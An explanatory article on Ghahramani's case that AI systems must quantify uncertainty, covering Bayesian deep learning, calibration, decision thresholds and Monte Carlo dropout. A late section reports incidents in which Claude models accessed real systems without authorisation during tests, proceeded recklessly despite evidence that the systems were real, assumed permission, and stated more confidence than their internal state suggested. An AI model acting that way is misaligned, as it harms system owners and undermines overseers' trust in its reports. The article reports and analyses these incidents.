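# Zoubin Ghahramani's case that AI systems must know what they don't know

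## What does it mean for a machine to know what it doesn't know?

Zoubin Ghahramani holds a chair in information engineering at the University of Cambridge and is a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Before joining Google, he worked at Uber, where he became chief scientist in March 2017 (Marinova, 2017, *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*). His field is probabilistic machine learning, which uses probabilities to represent whatever a learning system cannot observe directly. Since at least 2015, he has argued that a machine whose decisions matter must represent and report its own uncertainty.

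A machine knows what it doesn't know if it assigns low confidence to the answers that are likely to be wrong. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the phrase to explain "uncertainty quantification", the technical name for the problem. One of their examples is a self-driving car that sounds an alarm when it encounters a scene it cannot handle.

### One setting of the weights, or all of them

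A neural network is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an eye scan, and computes an output, such as the probability that the retina is diseased. The output also depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $w$; a modern network may have tens of millions or far more. Ordinary training takes a data set $D$ of inputs with known answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit those answers well. It produces one setting of the weights, which the network uses for every later prediction. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes relying on this single setting as a decision to "bet everything on one hypothesis".

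Many settings of a neural network usually fit the training data well, so betting on just one is risky. Wilson points to work that found large regions of settings that fit the training data about equally well but make meaningfully different predictions on new inputs. Ordinary training returns only one setting from such a region, so it doesn't reveal the disagreement that would have shown that the data hadn't settled the answer.

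Bayesian learning keeps the other settings in play. It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which gives a probability to each possible setting before any data come in. The data then change those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

A setting's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that setting. Probability therefore shifts toward the settings that made the data more likely. The resulting distribution, $p(w\mid D)$, is called the posterior. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each.

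Ghahramani's (2015) review article in *Nature*, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, illustrates Bayes' rule with a single unknown: whether a patient has a rare disease that affects about 1.1 people in 100,000. One symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. If a patient has the symptom, the probability of disease rises to about 0.09%, which is about eighty times the starting figure but still tiny. A genetic marker that indicates a predisposition has a similar effect by itself. A patient with both the symptom and the marker has a 6% chance of having the disease. The same rule applies to a neural network's millions of weights, and each posterior becomes the prior for the next data.

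What a user wants, though, is an answer about a new input, and the weights are only a means to it. The Bayesian answer is the predictive distribution, the probabilities that the model gives to all possible answers $y$ for one input $x$:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Here $p(y\mid x,w)$ is the probability that one setting of the weights gives to the answer $y$, and $p(w\mid D)$ is that setting's posterior probability, meaning how probable it is given the data. The integral adds up the product of the two over every setting, which gives an average of the predictions weighted by posterior probability.

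Suppose only three settings are possible, with posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that for a given scan the predicted chance of disease under each is 90%, 60% and 20%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04, or 67%. A training procedure that kept only the most probable setting would give 90%.

Wilson notes that the two procedures give nearly the same number when the posterior is concentrated almost entirely on one setting, so the Bayesian average matters most when the data leave many settings plausible. It also requires a great deal of computation. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network, and Rudner and Toner observe that the approximations used in practice lose the guarantee that exact inference would provide. Even the exact integral gives the right uncertainty only for someone who accepts the prior and the form of the network, and either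 may describe the world poorly.

### Noise and model uncertainty

In his review, Ghahramani distinguishes three levels of uncertainty. The lowest is measurement noise, such as blur in an image. The next is uncertainty about a model's parameters, such as which coefficients of a linear regression will predict new data well. The highest is uncertainty about the model's structure, such as whether a linear regression or a neural network is appropriate, and how many layers a network should have.

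Much of the later literature makes do with two categories. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the outcome that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model or parameter setting is right, and more data can reduce it. Measurement noise belongs to the first category, while doubts about parameters and about structure both belong to model uncertainty. (The review itself uses the words "model uncertainty" more widely, even for the effect of noisy measurements.)

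The predictive formula represents noise in $p(y\mid x,w)$, since the outcome may be uncertain even when the weights are fixed, and uncertainty about parameters in $p(w\mid D)$. It does not cover uncertainty about structure, because the integral runs over the weights of one given kind of network. To include that, Ghahramani applies Bayes' rule again to whole classes of models and weighs each class by how well it accounts for the data.

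Two coins show why the distinction matters. One has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses. The other is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability, and nobody has tossed it yet. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. For the first coin, the uncertainty is all noise, and another thousand tosses would leave the estimate at about 50%. A single toss of the second coin would reveal which kind it is and remove all the uncertainty. The two cases differ in how much the plausible hypotheses disagree, which the 50% figure alone doesn't show. Every plausible hypothesis about the first coin puts the probability of heads at roughly 50%, while the two hypotheses about the second put it at 100% and 0%.

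Ghahramani argues that model uncertainty still matters with very large data sets. Classical results show that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters shrinks to a single point as data accumulate. But he points out that many large data sets are really large collections of small ones. A hospital system, for example, may have records on millions of patients but very little data on the patient being treated.

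### Calibration

A predictive distribution can be wrong, and the usual way to check it is to measure its calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence each, about 90 are right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 99 are right, it is underconfident.

Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts this way. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) call rain forecasts calibrated if, for every probability $f$, rain follows a forecast of $f$ with frequency $f$. They compared 14 months of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places with the rain that fell. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the channel gave a same-day chance of 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

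Calibration is easy to confuse with being right or being informative. Three imaginary forecasters, Ana, Ben and Cara, predict rain over 200 days in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Sixty of the 200 days are wet.

Ana says "30% chance of rain" every morning, and it rains on 30% of those days. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Bickel and Kim call such a forecast "well calibrated, but not sharp", where sharp means close to 0% or 100%. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, sees little value for planning in forecasts like Ana's beyond what past climate records already offer.

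Ben says 90% on 50 of the days, and 45 of them are wet. He says 10% on the other 150, and 15 of them are wet, so he is perfectly calibrated too. If we treat the forecasts as yes-or-no predictions, Ana in effect always predicts a dry day and is right 70% of the time, while Ben is right 90% of the time. Cara says 99% whenever Ben says 90%, and 1% whenever he says 10%. She is as accurate as Ben but badly calibrated, because one in ten of her near-certain forecasts is wrong.

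The same thing happens with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* describes an image classifier that is right half the time. If it reports 50% confidence on every image, it is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person when confidence is too low. If it instead reports 80% confidence on half the images and 20% on the other half, and is right at those rates, rejecting the low-confidence half raises accuracy on the images it still answers from 50% to 80%. Scores of 90% and 70% on the same two halves would be overconfident but would separate the images equally well, though the user would need images with known answers to choose a confidence cutoff.

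Calibration by itself is good for estimating averages, such as how often a system will err over a month of use. Ghahramani's case also depends on catching individual errors, which requires the system to be less confident on inputs it is more likely to get wrong.

Poor calibration on familiar kinds of data can often be fixed. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) presents a training procedure that corrects the probabilities of any model, including neural networks, without sacrificing overall performance. But any such correction has to learn from inputs with known answers, so the problem is harder when those aren't available.

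### Unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is one unlike the data the model learned from. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. Ideally, the model's confidence would be low in the snow, but an ordinary classifier's may well be high because of how it produces its probabilities.

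The network computes a score for each category, which can be any number. The softmax, the last step, then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With two categories, the result depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives each category 50%, and a larger gap gives the higher-scoring category a larger share. The softmax doesn't measure how far the input is from the training data. A classifier with a single input $x$, trained on values between −1 and 1, might compute a gap of $2x$. At $x=1$, the edge of the training range, the gap is 2 and the classifier's confidence is 88%. At $x=5$, far outside that range, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, because the gap keeps growing with $x$.

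In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) describe a case in which a model classifies a point far from its training data with probability 1. They argue that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence, when it is only the output of one setting of the weights.

Rudner and Toner add a problem that no choice of weights can fix. A network that reads handwritten zip codes has ten possible answers, the digits 0 to 9, and their probabilities must sum to one. If a squashed bug covers the digit, the network must still divide all the probability among those ten answers. Developers could add an eleventh answer, "none of the above", but the network would have to learn it from examples, and developers do not have examples of everything that might appear on an envelope.

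Averaging over the posterior can help with the runaway confidence. Suppose ten settings of a flexible network fit the training data equally well, but at some distant point six give a gap of +10 and four a gap of −10. Each setting alone is almost certain, but averaging their probabilities gives 60%, which reflects the uncertainty much better. Ghahramani's review illustrates the same behaviour with a curve fitted through a few observations, where the band of uncertainty widens away from the data. Gal and Ghahramani's method approximates such an average using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Averaging lowers confidence only if the settings disagree at the distant point, which is not guaranteed. Rudner and Toner warn that separately trained networks may all give the same wrong answer, creating a false impression of confidence.

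A good calibration score on familiar data also doesn't show that a machine knows what it doesn't know, because calibration is an average over a particular mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to both clear and blurred scans, but is right on 95% of the clear ones and 70% of the blurred ones. In the hospital where its makers tested it, 80% of these scans are clear, so it is right exactly 90% of the time. A second hospital has an older machine, and half its scans are blurred. The classifier is just as accurate on each kind of scan as before, but its overall accuracy falls to 82.5% while its confidence stays at 90%. The gap could be larger for a kind of scan that wasn't in the test, where the classifier could report 90% confidence with any level of accuracy.

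Rudner and Toner say that a model calibrated on its training data is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on meaningfully different data, and ICLR Blogposts lists the problem as open. Engineers who foresee the change can collect scans from the second hospital, have doctors label them and measure calibration again, but they won't have labelled scans for a change that nobody foresaw.

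## Why does Ghahramani think safe decisions depend on it?

Ghahramani made his argument in pieces over several years. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The same data fit many models, so a machine's predictions are uncertain.
2. The right action depends on how uncertain they are.
3. Deep neural networks represent their uncertainty poorly and can be confidently wrong.
4. So nobody can rely on their confidence in critical uses such as driving or medicine.

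Ghahramani gives the first two premises in the 2015 review. He writes that many models can be consistent with the observed data, so it is uncertain which one is appropriate, and that the consequences of actions are uncertain too. He adds that good decisions depend on knowing the probabilities of the different outcomes and their relative payoffs.

Ghahramani notes in the review that the networks behind recent advances in speech recognition, image classification and predicting words in text did not explicitly represent uncertainty about their own structure or weights. He doesn't use this as an argument against deep learning. Those problems come with large amounts of data, so he sets them aside and concentrates on problems where "a decision may depend on the amount of uncertainty".

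Discussing trust in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2016 University of Cambridge feature article, Ghahramani says that machines making decisions should be clear about how far they have got from uncertainty towards certainty: "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us." The same article quotes his colleague Adrian Weller, who wanted AI systems to detect changes in their surroundings, raise an alert and perhaps shift to a "safety mode". Weller's proposal goes further than Ghahramani's remark because it concerns what the machine should do once it is unsure.

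Ghahramani criticized deep networks as "poor at representing uncertainty" in his 2017 Strachey Lecture at the University of Oxford, when he was helping to set up Uber's AI laboratory. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer with great confidence. He could accept mistakes, but if a network makes them confidently, users don't know when to trust its answers, and engineers can't rely on it in critical systems for health care or self-driving cars. If his car's software put the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 0.1, he said, "I want that to mean 10%". Outside the range of its training data, he wanted a model to answer, in effect, "I don't really know".

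Adversarial examples are rather weak support for such a general conclusion. They show that a network can be confidently wrong when someone sets out to fool it, but not how often it is confidently wrong in ordinary use. The softmax's extreme confidence far from the training data is a better reason to worry, since it can occur without an adversary.

Knight (2018), in *Google and others are building AI systems that doubt themselves*, reports a conversation with Ghahramani for *MIT Technology Review*. Knight quotes him only about tools, saying he wanted "a rock-solid framework for deep learning" that would make it easier to represent uncertainty. The claim that uncertainty could make AI programs "less prone to blunders" is Knight's paraphrase. The article's warning about fatal errors by self-driving cars comes from Dustin Tran, who was working on the problem at Google.

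In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released a podcast episode about Ghahramani's work. According to the company's summary, which doesn't quote him, today's AI answers "with unwavering authority" even when it is wrong. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint in a February interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026). He said that an AI's answer usually comes with either no good indication of confidence or a claim of complete certainty. Tao was talking about the words a language model writes, which could be badly calibrated even if the probabilities the network computes, the subject of the Oxford lecture, were accurate, or the reverse.

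Ghahramani's basic view changed little over this period. In both the review and the lecture, he describes probability theory as the language of uncertainty, just as calculus is the language of rates of change, and denies that large data sets make it unnecessary. But his target changed. In 2015 he left large-scale pattern recognition out of the argument, but by 2017 he was naming deep networks as a problem, and he soon wanted to repair them from within. Word prediction, one of the tasks he had set aside, is now the basis of the language models that the podcast's summary refers to.

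Safety was only part of Ghahramani's interest. He told the Oxford audience that his main motivation was automating the manual work in machine learning, and he acknowledged at the end that the probabilistic framework he favored "isn't the only way to do machine learning".

### When should the car brake?

Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose that braking needlessly costs 1, hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is ahead. Driving on has an expected cost of $1000p$. Braking costs 1 only if nobody is there, so its expected cost is $1-p$. The car should brake when

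$$1000p>1-p,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{1}{1001},$$

which is just under 0.1%.

Now suppose that 1% of scenes of a certain kind contain a pedestrian. The expected loss from driving on is 10, compared with about 1 from braking, so the car should brake. But if its model puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.01%, the software calculates an expected loss of only 0.1 from driving on, and the car doesn't brake.

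Measuring accuracy in the usual sense would not reveal the problem. "No pedestrian" is the most probable answer whether the chance of a pedestrian is 0.01% or 1%. Two networks could therefore have the same accuracy because they gave the same answer in every scene, even if only one reported probabilities that made the car brake when it should.

Not every error in the probability matters, though. A model that reported 0.2% in the same scene would be wrong by a factor of five, but the car would still brake. Overestimating the risk also does less harm here. If the true rate were 0.01% and the model reported 1%, the car would brake, for a loss of about 1, when driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.1.

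So the estimates have to be accurate near the threshold, and for rare but serious harms the threshold is very low. Such low estimates are hard to check. If a calibrated model gives each of 10,000 scenes a 0.01% chance of containing a pedestrian, only about one scene will contain one. Testers would need tens of thousands of labelled scenes to tell an accurate estimate from one that is a few times too low.

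### Is a single probability the right way to represent ignorance?

Ghahramani's review gives two arguments for representing the car's uncertainty as a probability. One comes from the physicist Richard Cox, who set out conditions that any reasonable measure of belief should meet. For example, two valid ways of reasoning about the same proposition should give it the same degree of belief. These conditions imply that degrees of belief must obey all the rules of probability.

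The other is the Dutch-book argument, which treats a degree of belief as the odds at which an agent would bet. Suppose software gives 60% to "pedestrian" and 60% to "no pedestrian". It should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a pedestrian, and another 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if there isn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and pay £1 whatever happens, so the software loses 20p. The Dutch-book theorems show that any agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept some set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money.

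Both arguments are about consistency, and a consistent system can still be badly wrong. The model that assigned 0.01% to a pedestrian assigned the other 99.99% to an empty road. Those numbers follow the rules of probability, so no bookmaker could guarantee a profit by betting against them, but the car drove on when it should have braked. The arguments give a reason to use probabilities, but they don't ensure that those probabilities are calibrated.

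Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* that no single probability distribution can fully express some kinds of ignorance, such as not knowing what is in a deck of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 only if the deck is complete and standard, but an unknown deck might have duplicates, jokers or missing cards. They want models to output something broader, such as a range of probabilities or a set of distributions (a "credal set").

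They don't answer Cox or the Dutch-book argument directly, but both arguments rely on assumptions they could reject. Cox's conditions require a single number for each belief. The Dutch-book argument requires a single price at which the agent will take either side of a bet. An agent that puts the probability of a pedestrian between 20% and 80% could buy the £1 ticket for 20p or less, sell it for 80p or more, and refuse to trade in between. If it treats the opposite ticket the same way, nobody can make a guaranteed profit from the agent. The two arguments therefore show how beliefs must fit together if each is a single number, but not whether each should be a single number.

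A Bayesian can reply that the posterior already contains what the single number leaves out. Much as with the two coins, the posterior is concentrated on one composition for the standard deck and spread over many for the unknown one. Manchingal and colleagues accept that placing priors over priors might deal with some of their objections, though it would take a lot of computation. Their objection about the choice of prior is harder to answer. Someone has to choose a prior even for a system with no past data, and when data are scarce, that partly arbitrary choice can strongly influence the result.

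Ranges also create a difficulty when the car has to act. If the model reports a range from 0.01% to 1%, the braking threshold lies inside it, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to brake. A worst-case rule would make the car brake, but it would also make the car brake constantly on a wholly unfamiliar road, where the range might run from 0% to 100%. Manchingal and colleagues also describe using the centre of the set as a single estimate. Here that gives about 0.5%, so the car brakes, but the decision again depends on a single probability.

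They don't propose abandoning Bayesian methods, and they acknowledge that decisions based on sets can require a lot of computation and that most of their methods lack statistical guarantees. They agree with Ghahramani that a machine must represent its ignorance, but disagree about how it should do so.

### Could a cautious design do without it?

A machine can also be safe because its designers never let it do anything dangerous. A shuttle that moves at walking pace, or a drug pump with a mechanical limit on the dose, can be safe no matter how overconfident its software is.

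The cost of caution depends on how often it is unnecessary. Suppose that the car meets 1,000 scenes, of which 990 have a 0.01% chance of a pedestrian and ten have a 1% chance. With the same costs as before, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected collisions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0.199 | 199 |
| Always brake | 0 | about 1,000 |
| Brake only in the ten riskier scenes | 0.099 | about 109 |

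Always braking is the safest policy and requires no estimate of uncertainty, which suggests that Ghahramani's conclusion is too strong if it means that no machine can be safe without such estimates. But nobody would want a car that always brakes. With good estimates, the car can halve its expected number of collisions by stopping ten times. The estimates therefore let a machine be reasonably safe while remaining useful.

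Cautious designs still require some estimation. The engineer who sets the shuttle's top speed has to judge in advance the range of its sensors and how quickly it can stop, and that judgement holds only in conditions the engineer foresaw. Weller's safety mode is a compromise in which the machine becomes cautious only when its surroundings change, but it needs some way to detect the change.

Barriers can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which is a point in favour of conservative design.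 It also argues that its models should behave appropriately when other defences fail.

### Does good uncertainty help if the goals are wrong?

On Ghahramani's account, a good decision depends on both probabilities and payoffs, though his argument is mostly about the probabilities. If the car's designers had set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold for braking would rise to 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a car with an accurate estimate of 1% would not brake.

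The Anthropic incidents, which are not Ghahramani's example, show that the two kinds of failure can occur together. In the case that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Part of the problem was how it read that evidence. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. This is close to the failure Ghahramani warns about, a confident conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

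But greater doubt did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour. Anthropic re-ran it from points partway through the task, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better probabilities alone would not fix this fault, which Anthropic calls recklessness. A car with the same fault would report a rising chance of a pedestrian and keep going until the person was in plain view.

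The evidence is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may not match whatever estimate guides its actions. Anthropic initially took the models' statements about the simulation at face value and later said it should have been more careful. Its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, and rarely questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had given permission, the model went ahead much less often. More doubt about whether it had permission might well have helped.

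Some researchers want to build uncertainty into AI systems more deeply. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that mainly aims to model what is true, with honesty about uncertainty, rather than to please people. According to Skeptic magazine, the computer scientist Stuart Russell would also make AI systems uncertain about their goals. He thinks designers should build systems that keep learning what people value instead of giving machines a fixed objective.

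Ghahramani's framework can accommodate Russell's idea by treating the cost of a collision as another unknown quantity with a probability distribution. If the car's software assigns equal probability to costs of 10 and 1,000, the average is 505, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, and the car brakes at 1%. But the designers have to include the right possibilities. If the software includes only costs between 5 and 10, the threshold stays above 9% however the probability is divided among them, so the car does not brake at 1%.

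## How did he and Yarin Gal get uncertainty out of an ordinary neural network?

In 2015 Ghahramani and Yarin Gal, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, posted a method for estimating model uncertainty with networks that engineers were already training. They presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, the following year. The method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a trained network several times on the same input, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

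Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits quirks of its training data that don't recur in new data. At each training step, the computer switches off each unit (an element that combines several inputs into one number) with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Engineers normally turn dropout off for prediction and scale the weights down to compensate, so the network gives one answer for each input. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, so the network gave different answers when run repeatedly on the same input. They argued that these answers approximate a Bayesian average.

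### From dropout to an approximate posterior

Computing the exact posterior requires $p(D)$, the probability of the data averaged over every possible setting of the weights. No formula gives this average for a typical neural network, and there are far too many settings to try them all. Ten trial values for each of 1,000 weights would give $10^{1000}$ settings.

Variational inference replaces the calculation with a search. It takes a family of simpler distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the one closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By Bayes' rule, this divergence splits into three terms:

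$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=-\int q(w)\log p(D\mid w)\,dw+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)+\log p(D)$$

The intractable term, $\log p(D)$, is the same for every $q$, so it doesn't affect the search. The first term is small when settings drawn from $q$ fit the data well, and the second is small when $q$ is close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani's choice of $q$ is dropout. If $M_i$ is the matrix of learned weights in layer $i$, a random setting of that layer is

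$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

Each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and it multiplies column $j$ of the matrix, so a zero removes everything that unit $j$ passes to the layer. Because $p_i$ is the probability of keeping a unit, a dropout rate of 10% means $p_i=0.9$. A network with 1,000 such units has $2^{1000}$ thinned versions, all made from the same learned weights, whereas earlier variational methods had doubled the number of parameters.

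Ordinary training with dropout minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|W_i\|^2+\|b_i\|^2\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_n$ is the known answer to example $n$, $\hat y_n$ is the thinned network's answer, and $E$ is the error. The second sum is weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squares of the weights $W_i$ and of the biases $b_i$, which are constants added to the units' inputs.

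The variational objective has the same form as the dropout training objective. Drawing one random mask per example turns its first term into the error of networks with some units dropped. With a Gaussian prior and wide layers, its second term is approximately a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay. On this view, anyone who had trained a network with dropout and suitable weight decay had already done approximate Bayesian inference.

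The posterior belongs to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A covariance function specifies how closely the values at any two inputs are related. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani start from a covariance function that averages over infinitely many random hidden units. Sampling only $K$ of them turns the process into a neural network with $K$ hidden units and a prior over its weights. The result holds for any depth, provided dropout comes before every layer of weights.

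### Running the network several times

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay as usual.
2. Run it $T$ times on a new input $x$ with dropout on, drawing fresh masks each time, to get answers $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$.
3. Use the mean of the answers as the prediction and their spread as the model uncertainty.

For a network that predicts a single number, the mean and variance of the predictive distribution are approximately

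$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2},\qquad \tau=\frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

The precision $\tau$ is one divided by the variance of the noise, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, and $l$ is the prior length-scale, which the user makes smaller if they expect the function to vary quickly. Suppose four passes give 10, 12, 11 and 15, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 3.5. With $p=0.9$, $l=1$, $N=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the precision is 4.5, so noise adds about 0.2 to the variance. This noise term is the same for every input, so only the spread of the passes can distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one.

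A classifier's passes give probabilities, and averaging them can hide disagreement. Suppose that a network estimates the chance that a skin lesion is malignant, and makes four passes on each of two images:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.98, 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean entropy of the passes | 1 bit | 0.11 bits |
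| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.89 bits |

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question it is $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. Subtracting the mean entropy of the passes from the entropy of their mean gives the mutual information between the answer and the weights. This is near zero for image A, because the thinned networks all agree that the probability is about 50%, as the plausible hypotheses did about the well-tested coin. It is higher for image B, because each network is nearly certain but they contradict one another, so a doctor's diagnosis would show which of them were wrong.

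In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017), Gal, Islam and Ghahramani used this mutual-information measure, which Ghahramani had helped develop in 2011, to choose which images an expert should label. They began with 20 labelled handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and added ten at a time. They needed 335 added images to reach a 5% error rate when they chose those with the highest mutual information, and 835 when they chose at random.

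But choosing the images whose most probable answer had the lowest averaged probability took only 295, and that rule cannot distinguish image A from image B. The digit experiment therefore supports using dropout's averaged predictions to choose images, but does not show that separating disagreement from noise helps further. On 900 photographs of skin lesions, the simpler rule failed because it gave every candidate the same score. Choosing by mutual information improved the classifier faster than choosing at random on both random test splits, though the classifier's measured performance differed widely between them.

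### What did the 2016 experiments find?

The 2016 paper's first test used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then tested how they extrapolated. None reproduced the seasonal cycle. At a distant point, a five-layer network with dropout off predicted the average of the data with high confidence, which was clearly wrong. Its prediction was still wrong with dropout on, but had a wide band of uncertainty around it.

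The width of the uncertainty band depended on the type of unit. With ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, the band widened away from the data. With tanh units, whose output levels off, it stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. They expected this difference because each type of unit corresponds to a different covariance function. An engineer who picks a unit for other reasons is therefore also choosing how the network's uncertainty will behave far from the data.

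In a second test, they rotated an image of the digit 1 through 12 positions and passed each image through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, the probabilities from different passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and they suggested asking a person for the label. The test used a single digit, so it doesn't show how often a wide spread accompanies a mistake. The network also had dropout before only one of its layers, which makes it Bayesian in that layer alone.

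The third test compared Gal and Ghahramani's method with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another way of approximating a Bayesian neural network. It used ten standard regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number such as a house price. The table gives the results for three of them. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true answer, so it penalises both confident errors and needless vagueness.

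| Data set (examples) | Measure | Variational | Probabilistic backpropagation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | Error | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| | Log-likelihood | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Protein structure (45,730) | Error | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 |
| | Log-likelihood | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics (308) | Error | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| | Log-likelihood | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

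Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten data sets. Its error was lower than probabilistic backpropagation's on seven, equal on two and higher on the yacht data, though some differences were smaller than the standard errors. These are good results for a method that needs no new kind of network. But the test examples were random samples from the same data as the training examples, so the comparison gives little evidence about how dropout handles unfamiliar inputs. A better log-likelihood can also come partly from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

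The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward from red circles and losing it from green ones. The usual approach is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Gal and Ghahramani's agent instead made one pass with a random mask and took the action that looked best in that pass, so it explored more where the thinned networks disagreed. After an initial random phase, its average reward exceeded 1 within 25 batches of training, while the usual approach took 175. Their agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to its still making random moves.

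### Does the spread shrink as the data grow?

A Bayesian agent should explore less as it learns more, because its posterior narrows. According to *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), Ian Osband pointed out in 2016 that the dropout distribution doesn't narrow in this way.

A network with a single weight $m$ shows why. Suppose it predicts $zmx$, where $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the data follow $y=10x$ exactly. Without weight decay, minimising the squared error gives $m=10$. The network then predicts $10x$ on 90% of passes and 0 on the rest, so its predictions have a standard deviation of $3|x|$. This standard deviation is the same after ten million examples as after ten, whereas an exact posterior would have settled on 10 long before the ten-millionth.

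Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that duplicating the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They called the result "somewhat contrived", and it holds weight decay fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula would halve weight decay when the data double. Even with that change, the dropout rate would stay the same. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) also warned that the dropout rate effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance.

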